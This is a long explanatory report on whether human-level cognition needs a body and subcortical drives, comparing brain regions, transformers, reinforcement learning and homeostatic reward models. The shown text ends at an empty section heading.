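# Whether human-level cognition requires a body and subcortical motivation systems

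## The question and the terms it depends on

Researchers in cognitive science, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether human-level cognition requires a body and subcortical motivation systems. Humans are animals with senses and muscles, and they get hungry and tired. Their subcortical structures, which lie beneath the brain's folded outer sheet, the cerebral cortex, keep them alive and make some outcomes matter more to them than others. The AI systems that now write software and draft documents have neither a body nor these structures. They are large networks of repeated units whose abilities come mostly from training, and in that respect they resemble the cortex more than the rest of the brain. The dispute is over whether such a network can match the economically important thinking of people, or whether the body and subcortical structures contribute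 something to thought that training cannot replace.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces the disagreement over whether thought depends on the senses back to Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image, and to Plato and Descartes, who held that the intellect can work without the senses. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, describe a modern version in AI research. Functionalists treat intelligence as information processing that could run on any hardware, while proponents of embodied cognition hold that an intelligent agent must interact with the real world. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require embodiment, meaning a physical body through which a system senses and acts. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes instead that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though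 perhaps not sufficient.

If human-level cognition requires a body or inborn drives, developers cannot reach it just by training larger networks with more text and computing power. They will have to build robots, or software with internal states of its own to protect. If it requires neither, the lack of a body or drives would not by itself be a reason to expect larger networks to fall short.

### The parts of the brain

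Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) gives the standard neuron counts, which her group obtained by reducing brain tissue to a uniform suspension and counting the cells. The BioNumbers database entry *Distribution of neurons in adult brain* draws on the same measurements and adds counts for the regions outside the cortex and the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the head.

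| Part | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | about 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | about 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Everything else | under 1 billion | 0.8% | 8% |

The cortex handles detailed perception, language, planning and deliberate reasoning. The cerebellum corrects the timing and accuracy of movements and helps to make practised skills automatic. "Everything else" includes four structures that matter for what follows:

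- The basal ganglia help to select which action to start, and learn from reward.
- The thalamus passes most sensory signals to the cortex and carries traffic between cortical areas.
- The hypothalamus monitors energy, water and temperature, and produces hunger and thirst.
- The brainstem runs breathing and heartbeat and keeps the rest of the brain awake.

Some theorists divide the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, whose circuits are largely set by the genome. *Contributions of Lower Structures to Higher Cognition* (Saban and Gabay, 2023) follows the convention that "subcortical" includes the cerebellum.

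The number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than the well-known figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that this figure is based on four male brains, which place the average for men anywhere between 73 and 99 billion, and that a second group using the same technique on five elderly women got a range of 61 to 73 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The proportions between regions seem more reliable. Herculano-Houzel cites two older estimates for the cerebellum, 70 and 101 billion, and even the lower one is more than three times the highest cortical average.

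So a network that resembles the cortex resembles the part of the brain with most of its mass but less than a fifth of its neurons. Neuron counts are a poor guide to importance, though. The regions in the last row of the table have under one per cent of the neurons, and they include the circuits that control breathing.

### Transformers, pretraining and reinforcement learning

A transformer is the type of network behind most large language models, the systems that chatbots run on. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of nearly identical layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the ones before it, weights those earlier tokens by relevance, and blends in information from them in proportion to the weights. A small network then processes each result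 separately. After the last layer, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The numbers that govern these calculations are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A well-known 2020 model had 175 billion parameters (Bakshi, 2026, *What General Intelligence Requires*).

Pretraining largely sets the network's parameters by training it to predict text. For example, given "She had not eaten since morning, so she was", the network outputs probabilities for what comes next. If it gave the actual next word, "hungry", the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then does the same for the next piece of text, over an enormous collection. Nobody has to label the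 text, because it already includes the words to be predicted. By the end, the network has learned a great deal about when people are hungry and what they do about it, without ever having been short of food itself.

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, a rule called the reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. In the usual formulation, the learner maximises the expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so many learners also keep a value function, a learned estimate of future reward from a given situation. Programs without bodies have reached superhuman play in chess and Go by this method, and developers also use it to train language models to give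 answers people prefer. The method does not specify where the reward function comes from. Animals get part of theirs from drives, which are inborn sources of motivation such as hunger, but people have to write a machine's reward function or build it from human judgements.

### Three meanings of "requires"

"Thinking requires a body" can mean that no possible system could think at the human level without one. It can also mean that a mind could not develop without one, even if a mature mind could carry on after losing it, or only that a body makes learning quicker or the results better. Claims about drives such as hunger can be divided the same way. One could claim that nothing without hunger could ever keep a company's books, or that a child who never felt hunger would not grow up able to keep them. A third claim, that accountants work harder because they have to eat, is much easier to believe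 than the other two.

Chalmers takes different but consistent positions on these claims. He argues against the thesis that any thinker must at some time have had the capacity to sense, where sensing includes the bodily senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being with no senses or mental imagery, that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description looks contradictory, so he asks whether any theory of the mind rules such a being out. Theories on which *all* thinking partly consists of bodily processes would, but he finds much better evidence for the weaker view that *some* thinking does. He concludes that pure thinkers are possible, but acknowledges that his arguments are quick and far from conclusive.

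He takes nearly the opposite view of human development, saying that a person born with no working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never come to think. He is lukewarm about the practical benefit of sensing, because the text-only version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored about as well on standardised exams as the version that also took images. That evidence comes from one old model and a narrow kind of test. His argument also covers sensing but not motivation, and the pure thinker would need something to make it start working on primes.

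Ma and Narayanan split the question in a similar way. They deny that intelligence needs a body, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise *first* in embodied systems, because it is hard to build a digital environment as rich and consistent as the physical world. This is a forecast about engineering, and it could be wrong without affecting their main argument.

Arguments that human-level cognition requires a body often offer evidence only that a body is useful. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, say that models require "internal embodiment" to generalise as people do, meaning internal states such as energy or temperature that the system must monitor and keep within bounds. Part of their evidence is that models which take images as well as text do badly with point-light displays, patterns of dots that people readily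 see as a human figure. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to see the figure. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did markedly better, though it could still fail when the display was rotated slightly. Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better architectures to fix such failures, and if they are right, the failures cannot show that a body is indispensable. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses the more careful verb "enable" in its title. It argues that an agent which can come to harm, and has a drive to persist, must keep its future options open in an unpredictable world, and therefore needs rich causal models of itself and its surroundings. That would explain why vulnerability helps, but it does not rule out other ways of acquiring the same models.

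Another argument relies on known examples. *NeuroAI and Beyond* observes that the only agents generally agreed to be intelligent have bodies, and that human abilities are continuous with those of other animals. This is a good reason to find out what bodies contributed to intelligence, but it is weak proof that they are necessary, since all these agents also have cells and a metabolism. Bakshi, who doubts that scaling alone will produce general intelligence, notes that human intelligence is a sample of one, so a theory has to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have.

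### The part and its job

An AI system has no hypothalamus. It does not follow that nothing in or around the system does what a hypothalamus does.

Hunger does at least four things. It detects that an animal is short of energy, interrupts what the animal is doing, makes food rewarding so that the animal learns which actions lead to it, and competes with other needs, so that a very hungry animal takes risks that a well-fed one avoids. A delivery robot programmed to go to its charger when its battery falls to 15 per cent has only the first two functions. It does not get better at finding chargers with practice. An engineer could add learning by training the robot with a reward for reaching a charger when its battery is low, and could add competition by weighing that reward against one for prompt deliveries. The robot would then have most of the functions of hunger without having a subcortical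 motivation system.

Saban and Gabay propose that many brain structures can support a given function. Their review gives the example of voluntary attention, which a learned cue directs to a place where something is about to appear. Neuroscientists have traditionally credited this ability to the frontal and parietal areas of the human cortex. Archer fish, which have no developed cortex, can do it too, although people hold their attention in place for longer.

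A particular task may not require every function that motivation systems serve. A program that drafts contracts in a data centre does not need to find its own electricity, because technicians supply it, but it does need some way to rank a finished contract above an abandoned one.

Kadambi and colleagues would say that the battery comparison leaves out what is special about hunger. They argue that signals from inside the body differ in kind from signals about the outside world, because an organism dies if it fails to keep its internal states within narrow limits. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment. They argue that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could take its place, provided the reward has some connection to real-world usefulness. The two groups disagree about whether having its own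 existence at stake teaches a learner anything that other hard goals do not. Training otherwise similar models with and without such a stake could provide evidence, but neither group had results from such an experiment. Kadambi and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had yet given a multimodal language model internal embodiment in the biological sense, and Ma and Narayanan's argument is purely theoretical.

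### What brain damage can show

Much of the evidence about what brain parts do comes from lesions, which are damage from stroke, disease, surgery or injury. If someone loses an ability after losing a part, and other explanations fail, then that person's brain relied on that part for that ability. This evidence is causal, so neuroscientists value it above scans that only show a region is active during a task.

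Evidence that one system depends on a part does not show that other systems do. A delivery robot will run flat in a corridor if someone cuts the wire from its battery sensor, but that doesn't mean every possible robot depends on such a wire. The same applies to people. Saban and Gabay report that patients with degeneration of the cerebellum and patients with disorders of the basal ganglia have different impairments in arithmetic. Both structures evidently contribute to arithmetic in people, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic without either.

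An ability can also be lost when the damaged part only supported it, without carrying out any of its steps, as a power supply supports a computer. A patient in a coma after brainstem damage cannot add because the cortex is no longer awake. Studying damage in adulthood can show what a mature brain relies on, but little about what it needed while growing. Saban and Gabay add that most lesion studies have tested only whether damage impairs a task, not how the missing part contributed.

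The reverse observation, that an ability survives the complete loss of a part, is often more informative. A single well-documented case refutes the claim that every human brain needs that part to exercise the ability. If the patient was born without the part, the case also refutes the claim that the ability cannot develop without it.

### Paid cognitive work as the standard

The answer also depends on what "human-level" means. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) focus on the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and quantum mechanics, and count embodiment among their essential ingredients, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They treat the replacement of people in jobs as a separate, more practical matter. This report uses the practical standard: a human-level system can do paid cognitive work, such as accounting,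 programming, legal drafting, research or management, to a level that an employer would accept from a competent professional. Whether such a system would be conscious is a different question.

The standard leaves out plumbing and the manual side of surgery, but it still requires more than good answers to exam questions. Jobs last for months, and a person who holds one has to learn its particulars, notice mistakes and keep going without constant instruction. Ma and Narayanan describe a test with similar demands. A language model with internet access and files for memory must earn a set sum of money by a deadline, for instance by selling code fixes or small software tools, while tracking which line of business pays best. A human helper transfers the money and gets past identity checks but only follows instructions, so every idea has to come from the model.

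## What the cortex does, and what a transformer shares with it

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex consists of one basic circuit repeated many times. His unit was the minicolumn, a narrow chain of roughly a hundred neurons running from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. Areas with very different functions look much alike under the microscope, and Mountcastle concluded that an area handles vision or touch because of what it connects to, especially the source of its signals.

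In work first reported in 1988, Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this by routing signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets, whose optic nerve fibres are still growing at birth. They removed the places where the fibres normally end and cut the ears' connection to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, which then passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to light, and many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the group rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a light shown to the normal hemisphere and another for a sound. When the group then showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could register, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light.

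These results don't show that every area of cortex can learn every function. The rewired ferrets had coarser vision than normal ones, and the map of preferred angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex. Hearing and vision are both senses, so the experiments leave open whether auditory cortex could take over planning. The visual signals also still reached the cortex through the thalamus, so the experiments aren't evidence that cortex can learn without the structures beneath it.

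Some differences between areas also appear too early for experience to explain. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* mapped gene activity cell by cell in the human fetal cortex and found a sharp border between the neuron subtypes of two neighbouring visual areas at mid-gestation, months before visual experience begins. Dániel Barabási, André Ferreira Castro and Florian Engert put more weight on inborn wiring in general. *A new model for neural circuit formation*, from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center, summarises their proposal that development itself builds circuits amounting to innate understanding, which is how many animals can solve complex problems just after birth.

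So the cortex is probably a general learner with a head start. AI developers have less to copy if Mountcastle was largely right, because one good design could serve for many kinds of thinking. If Barabási and his colleagues are right, a network that starts from random parameters lacks something animals are born with, though it might still learn the same things from more data.

### Learning and steering

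A general learner could learn almost anything, so something has to direct it. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although the parts of their brains that learn have much the same structure. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, tries to explain this difference by dividing the brain into learning and steering subsystems. He argues that the steering subsystem, which is largely inborn, supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes this proposal in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

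The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, the hippocampus (which stores memories of events), the cerebellum and the striatum, which is the input side of the basal ganglia. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, with contributions from regions such as the pallidum, on the output side of the basal ganglia. The learning subsystem therefore extends well below the cortex. If arithmetic depends on the cerebellum, it depends on a subcortical structure, but not necessarily on a drive.

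Byrnes's steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing because the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will come to represent, for example, a face. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre in the brainstem, detects faces, motion and threats with fixed circuits, so it can direct a baby's attention to faces before the cortex has learned to recognise them.

It is harder to explain how fixed circuits could respond to ideas that a person learns later. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, since no inborn circuit detects scientists. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. For example, a child may have an inborn reaction to angry faces. The predictor for that reaction receives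 signals from many cortical neurons, strengthens its connections to those whose activity tends to precede the reaction, and weakens the others. Eventually the thought of a botched lecture can activate the predictor, which sends the steering subsystem a signal it can use even though nothing in that subsystem represents lectures.

Songbirds offer some support for Byrnes's theory. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised one. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird evidence shows that a brain can compute rewards from what it has learned, but not that people have hundreds of Thought Assessors. The Asterisk essay acknowledges that the theory is far from validated in its details.

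Byrnes divides the brain by how its parts work rather than by their age, though his division sounds like the "triune brain", a theory that Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and that neuroscientists have since rejected. MacLean described a reptilian core, an emotional "limbic system" around it and a rational neocortex on top, each added at a later stage of evolution. This evolutionary account is wrong, because the ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a hypothalamus and a pallium, the tissue from which the cortex later developed. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. Byrnes also doesn't set reason against animal passion, because the steering subsystem supplies curiosity and compassion as well as hunger.

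Byrnes doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. He instead expects developers to build a system that learns continually, plans with a model of the world and gets its rewards from a hard-coded steering subsystem. But developers could write that subsystem in software, and Byrnes thinks general intelligence needs only a few of the things the human version supplies, such as curiosity early in learning. Many AI researchers think large enough language models can reach general intelligence without such an architecture. If they are right, the theory might still be true of brains, but we could infer little from it about what AI requires.

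### What the cell types show

In 2023 several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sorted millions of cells by the genes active in them. They found the greatest variety of neurons deep below the cortex. Neuroscientists had long expected to find it in the cortex, as the seat of higher thought, and one 2004 estimate put the number of cortical cell types as high as 1,000. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) argue that Byrnes's division explains why the variety is greater below the cortex.

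Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there. They describe the relation as a power law, *T* = *cN*ᵃ, where *T* is the number of types, *N* is the number of neurons and *c* is a constant. If the exponent *a* is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons. For example, a region with four times as many neurons would have twice as many types if *a* were 0.5, and eight times as many if *a* were 1.5. They report an exponent below 1 for the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and above 1 for the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum.

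Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning region gains capacity by adding copies of the same unit, much as engineers add parameters to a network. The human cortex grew to twice the size of the chimpanzee's within about six million years, largely because the cells that produce cortical neurons divided more. A steering region, by contrast, needs a separate circuit for each of many unrelated problems. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in order while checking that the animal isn't about to breathe in. They compare such circuits to tax software, where programmers have to write every rule separately.

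The pattern is good evidence that evolution built these regions in different ways, but weaker evidence that they divide into learner and teacher. The comparison covers only one species, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a cortex grows, and the number of types depends partly on how finely the software sorts the cells. The thalamus also fits the division poorly, since Chen and Macosko list it with the hypothalamus among the most diverse regions but assign it to neither subsystem. The preprint is not an independent test of Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the concept and take their cell types from the same 2023 atlas that Marblestone cites in the theory's favour.

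The timing of development offers some support. The Transmitter's *Constellation of studies charts brain development, offers dramatic revision* reports that in mice, GABAergic interneurons, a broad class of neurons, finish diversifying before birth in the hypothalamus, while new lineages still appear in the cortex after birth. We would expect this if the hypothalamus has to work from birth, but it does not show that experience produces the later cortical types.

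Cell counts are hard to apply to AI because a brain region can have many cell types without producing many drives. The retina, for example, has dozens of types of neuron, but nobody thinks it is a reward function. Much of the variety in the brainstem may serve functions like swallowing, which a text-based AI does not need. The counts therefore do not establish how much of the steering subsystem's complexity matters for thinking. They fit the view that general intelligence grew mostly by copying a few kinds of module, which is encouraging for developers who build larger networks.

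### The cortex and the transformer compared

Transformers and the cortex are both built from repeated units, but the resemblance is loose. A transformer's layers share one design but have different parameters, as patches of cortex share a circuit but have different connections. Within a layer, the transformer applies the same parameters to every token, whereas each patch of cortex has its own synapses and learns separately. The transformer's attention operation has no agreed counterpart in the cortex. The Asterisk essay says that the transformer owes little to the brain.

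The cortex and a transformer both seem to learn by prediction. Many neuroscientists think that the cortex continually predicts its incoming signals and adjusts its connections when its predictions are wrong. But a child predicts sights and sounds that depend partly on what the child does, while a model in pretraining predicts text that its outputs do not affect.

The cortex is also full of loops. Higher areas send signals back to lower ones, and neighbouring neurons excite and inhibit each other, so activity can circulate for some time before it produces a response. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers during a single pass. Each word the model produces then becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. Later passes can also use stored results from earlier words, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced, so the top layers' results return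 to the bottom only through the words the model writes. Each word carries little information, but a model that writes pages of working before it answers can send back many words, so the difference from the cortex is one of degree.

A more serious objection to the comparison has been that brains and transformers may learn by different rules. Developers train transformers by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output and calculates, for every parameter *w*, how much the error *E* would change if *w* changed slightly. The program then shifts each parameter by −η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Critics have long doubted that the brain could send each neuron its own feedback, since signals like dopamine spread widely. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence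 that individual neurons receive feedback on which way to adjust their activity. That removes one reason to think the two kinds of learning are fundamentally different, though a brain could produce individual feedback without backpropagation.

The whole brain uses about 20 watts, while a single processor of the kind that runs large models can draw several hundred. *NeuroAI and Beyond* attributes part of the gap to digital computers having to simulate neural networks, whereas the brain's physical material does the computing directly. It adds that analogue chips could do something similar in silicon. Energy use affects what a system costs to run, and so whether an employer would want it, but it doesn't limit what the system can work out.

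The cortex and a transformer differ most sharply in their connections to other structures. The cortex exchanges signals with the thalamus and sends output to the striatum. Cells in the brainstem supply it with dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which change how strongly its neurons respond and how readily they learn. A transformer contains no equivalent structures. Separate software calculates its errors during training, and engineers usually plan in advance how the learning rate will change. Marblestone argues that AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, while the choice of training signals remains underexplored. If he is right, current systems lack something closer to a hypothalamus than to a better cortex.

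In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared brain activity directly with activity in 43 language models by giving volunteers and models the same sentences. They fitted a linear formula to predict brain responses from a model's internal numbers, then tested it on sentences they had held back. The best transformers predicted nearly all of the variation that any model could be expected to explain, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

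Later work has made this result look less impressive. Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed widely used recordings, including ones from the 2021 study. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, so if researchers assign neighbouring moments at random to fitting and testing, a formula based only on when each response occurred can outperform a language model. With a stricter split, simple properties such as a sentence's length and position accounted for much of the models' success. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models through training and found that their match to the brain's language areas tracked their grasp of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. The match is therefore mainly evidence about language processing, and only weak evidence about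 whether a transformer plans or reasons as a person does.

### The case against starting with the cortex

All these comparisons assume that the cortex is the right part of the brain to use. The neurologist Josef Parvizi has argued that this assumption is a bias. Saban and Gabay, who take up his argument, quote his complaint that much research "does not see beyond the cerebral neocortex". The problem is partly due to equipment, since scalp electrodes mostly pick up the cortex and functional MRI is poor at detecting activity in small, deep structures. Researchers who expect to find thinking in the cortex also often choose scanner settings that cover the cerebellum poorly, and then find little there.

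Saban and Gabay distinguish three models of how the cortex and the subcortex share the work of higher cognition. In the first, the cortex does all of it. In the second, lower structures can support simple versions, but the cortex replaces them in species with a developed cortex. They favour the third, the "dynamic network" model, in which the cortex continues to use what lower structures compute. As part of their evidence, they cite an experiment by Collins and colleagues on judging which of two quantities is larger. Signals from the two eyes stay largely separate until they reach the cortex, so the experimenters could detect a subcortical contribution by controlling which eye saw which image. They found a contribution when people compared clusters of dots, but not when they compared Arabic numerals.

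That exception matters for paid work, since accountants work with numerals. Saban and Gabay would reply that the ability to handle numerals may grow out of the older sense of quantity, and they cite evidence that performance on the dot tasks predicts success in school mathematics. They hypothesize that the subcortex is essential for the *early development* of higher cognition. If they are right about people, a network modelled on the adult cortex alone would lack the foundation on which a child builds arithmetic. A language model might manage without that foundation, because it learns from text by people who already know arithmetic. Parvizi's criticism supports a more modest conclusion, that we can't infer from the literature that the cortex is enough, because researchers have studied the rest of the brain much less carefully.

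Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) object to the usual picture of the cortex as a deep hierarchy in which each area refines the output of the one before. In *How deep is the brain? The shallow brain hypothesis*, they point out that areas at every level, including the first to receive sensory signals, also connect directly with subcortical structures. A signal can therefore lead to action after only a few steps, and many of these short routes run in parallel with the hierarchy. If that is how brains get much of their speed and flexibility, AI developers may benefit from adding similar routes to deep networks. Transformers already have a partial version, because each layer adds its result to a running total that carries through to the output. The hypothesis is about wiring, so an engineer could adopt it in full without giving the system a body or drives.

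In *Understanding brain functional architecture through robotics*, Prescott and Wilson (2023) treat the brain as a layered control system. The spinal cord and brainstem can produce useful behaviour alone, and higher layers adjust or override it instead of working out every movement. Researchers can test such models by building them into robots, where a scheme that looks plausible on paper may fail. On this account, a cortex-like network alone resembles an upper layer with nothing underneath. That would be a serious defect in a robot that has to keep its balance while it plans a route. In office work, ordinary software can handle many routine steps, so a contract-drafting program can use a spell-checker or a calendar without learning how either works.

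## The hypothalamus and brainstem: arousal, drives and inborn reward

The hypothalamus and brainstem do four jobs that affect thinking. They keep the cortex awake, hold the body's internal states within bounds, trigger reactions that an animal has no time to learn, and direct a newborn's attention to things worth learning about. A machine might need an equivalent for some of these jobs but not others.

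### Keeping the cortex awake

Until the late 1940s, most researchers assumed that the cortex controlled its own sleep and waking. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reported that stimulating small groups of cells in an animal's brainstem activated the whole cortex. Damage there could make an animal drowsy or comatose. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, recalls that this shocked researchers who had treated the cortex as the seat of all higher functions.

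The brainstem cells send long fibres upwards, some directly to the cortex and others to the thalamus, and the chemicals they release make cortical neurons more ready to fire. If a stroke destroys enough of these cells, the patient falls into a coma even if the cortex is undamaged.

By contrast, people can stay conscious even while a surgeon removes large areas of their cortex. Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper removed pieces of cortex to treat severe epilepsy, using only local anaesthetic so that patients could talk during the operation. Their 1954 book drew on 750 such operations, in which patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information but stayed conscious.

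Human thought depends completely on arousal, but software needs little equivalent beyond a working computer and an instruction to run. The closest equivalent to a level of alertness may be the amount of computation a model uses on a question, which developers can set without copying anything from the brainstem.

### Regulating the body

The hypothalamus measures hunger largely through hormones in the blood. Leptin reflects how much fat the body has stored, insulin reflects its supply of carbohydrate, and ghrelin rises when the animal is hungry. These hormones act on a small region called the arcuate nucleus, where one group of neurons promotes eating and another suppresses it. Both connect to cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus that excite dopamine neurons, which help animals learn from reward.

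Other needs also have dedicated cells. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating these cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea, the urge to breathe, and the experience of social isolation. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. We can't tell from single cases how reliably this happens, but they suggest that inborn circuits affect more than the appetites people share with rats.

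Much of the body's regulation never reaches awareness. Breathing, for example, adjusts automatically while blood gases stay within normal limits. Outside those limits, a person feels suffocated and can hardly attend to anything else. Merker proposes that this happens because reflexes are no longer enough. The animal has to act, for example by clearing its airway or climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide, so the need has to influence the circuits that choose actions.

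### Inborn reactions and early attention

A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means that a bird is diving at it. A mouse that had to learn this from experience might be killed before it could. An inborn circuit in the superior colliculus detects the expanding shape and connects to other inborn circuits that make the mouse run away.

Many other reactions seem to be organised at this level. When researchers stimulate the midbrain or the hypothalamus and its surroundings, animals tend to produce whole, natural-looking behaviours such as exploring, eating or defending themselves. Merker reports that stimulation above or below these regions more often produces fragments of behaviour.

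Byrnes argues that fixed reactions make sense when an animal needs them from birth or when a single mistake could kill it. The same reasoning applies to some office work. For example, a bank would be wise to set a hard limit on the payments a program can make, which takes only an ordinary line of code, rather than wait for the program to learn from losses.

Newborns' attention to faces is a different kind of inborn bias, because its main benefit comes later. Soon after birth, babies turn their eyes and heads further to follow a moving pattern arranged like a face than one with the same features scrambled. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that a mechanism below the cortex produces this preference, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at. Psychologists disagree about what the mechanism detects, which could be just a pattern with more detail in its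 upper half. Such a crude detector might be good enough, since most things near a cot with that pattern are faces. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem also directs attention to the sounds of speech.

On this account, the inborn mechanism selects the data from which the cortex learns about people, but contains almost no knowledge about them itself. A language model doesn't have to pick out speech from its surroundings, because the people who assembled its training text had already selected the data.

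### How a need becomes a reward

An animal has to learn where to find food in a place its ancestors never saw, because fixed reactions can't supply that information. For it to learn this, something has to make food rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, noticed that established theories of bodily regulation explained why a hungry animal should eat, but not how it learns a complicated way of getting a meal. They also noticed that reinforcement learning, another established theory, explained how an animal learns to get rewards, but took the rewards as given.

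Their model defines drive as the distance between the body's present state and a set point, its ideal state. Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings about. A simplified version has only one need and uses squared distance. If *s* is the set point, *h* the present level of energy and *k* the energy in a meal, then the drive is

*D*(*h*) = (*s* − *h*)²

and the reward for the meal is

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*).

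With a set point of 100, a meal worth 20 units has these effects:

| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 80 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 400 | −400 |

The same meal is three times as rewarding to the hungriest animal as to one slightly short of food, and it is punishing to one that is already full. The model therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop eating.

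It also predicts that animals will avoid risk. Suppose an animal at level 60 can choose between a certain meal of 20 units and an even chance of 40 units or nothing. Both options provide 20 units of food on average. But the certain meal gives a reward of 1,200, while the gamble gives 1,600 if it succeeds and so averages only 800. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals avoid such risks because a large shortage, even an unlikely one, can kill them.

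Their full formula covers many needs. It raises the distance for each need to a power *n*, adds up the results and takes the *m*-th root of the total, with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1. Removing a given amount from a large total changes its root by less than removing the same amount from a small one, so a starving animal gets less reward from satisfying its other needs. As Keramati and Gutkin put it, "one does not play chess, or even search for sex, on an empty stomach". The simplified version lacks this effect because each squared distance would count separately.

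An animal that valued all future rewards equally would lose nothing by starving itself from 100 down to 60, a reward of −1,600, because it could gain 1,600 by eating its way back. The same would be true of any other excursion that ended where it began. But if each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, the round trip comes to −1,600 + 0.9 × 1,600, a loss of 160. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as an animal discounts the future at all, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also keeps its discounted drive lowest, so seeking reward and staying healthy are the same objective in the model.

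The brain can't wait for digestion before it assigns the reward, so in the model it estimates a meal's effect from taste and smell. An older experiment supports this. Thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube. Learning therefore depended on taste, although when the animals stopped drinking depended on the total amount of water they had received by either route. The estimate can be wrong, which may be why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

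Animals also act before a need arises. In another experiment, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell markedly on the first day but hardly at all by the eighth. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals became warmer than normal, showing that they had learned to heat themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learn the same response, because warming up early prevents a larger deviation later.

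The model is less convincing as an account of all reward. Keramati and Gutkin tested it mostly by simulating known results. To explain why people overeat rich food, they had to add a bonus for tastiness unrelated to need, and it isn't obvious what the set point would be for curiosity or pride. Still, the model has held up well enough for others to build on it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to how dopamine responses to salt depend on whether an animal is short of sodium.

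*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses this kind of reward in software agents, which suggests that a learner can have something like hunger without being alive or having a body, even a robot's.

### Animals without a cortex

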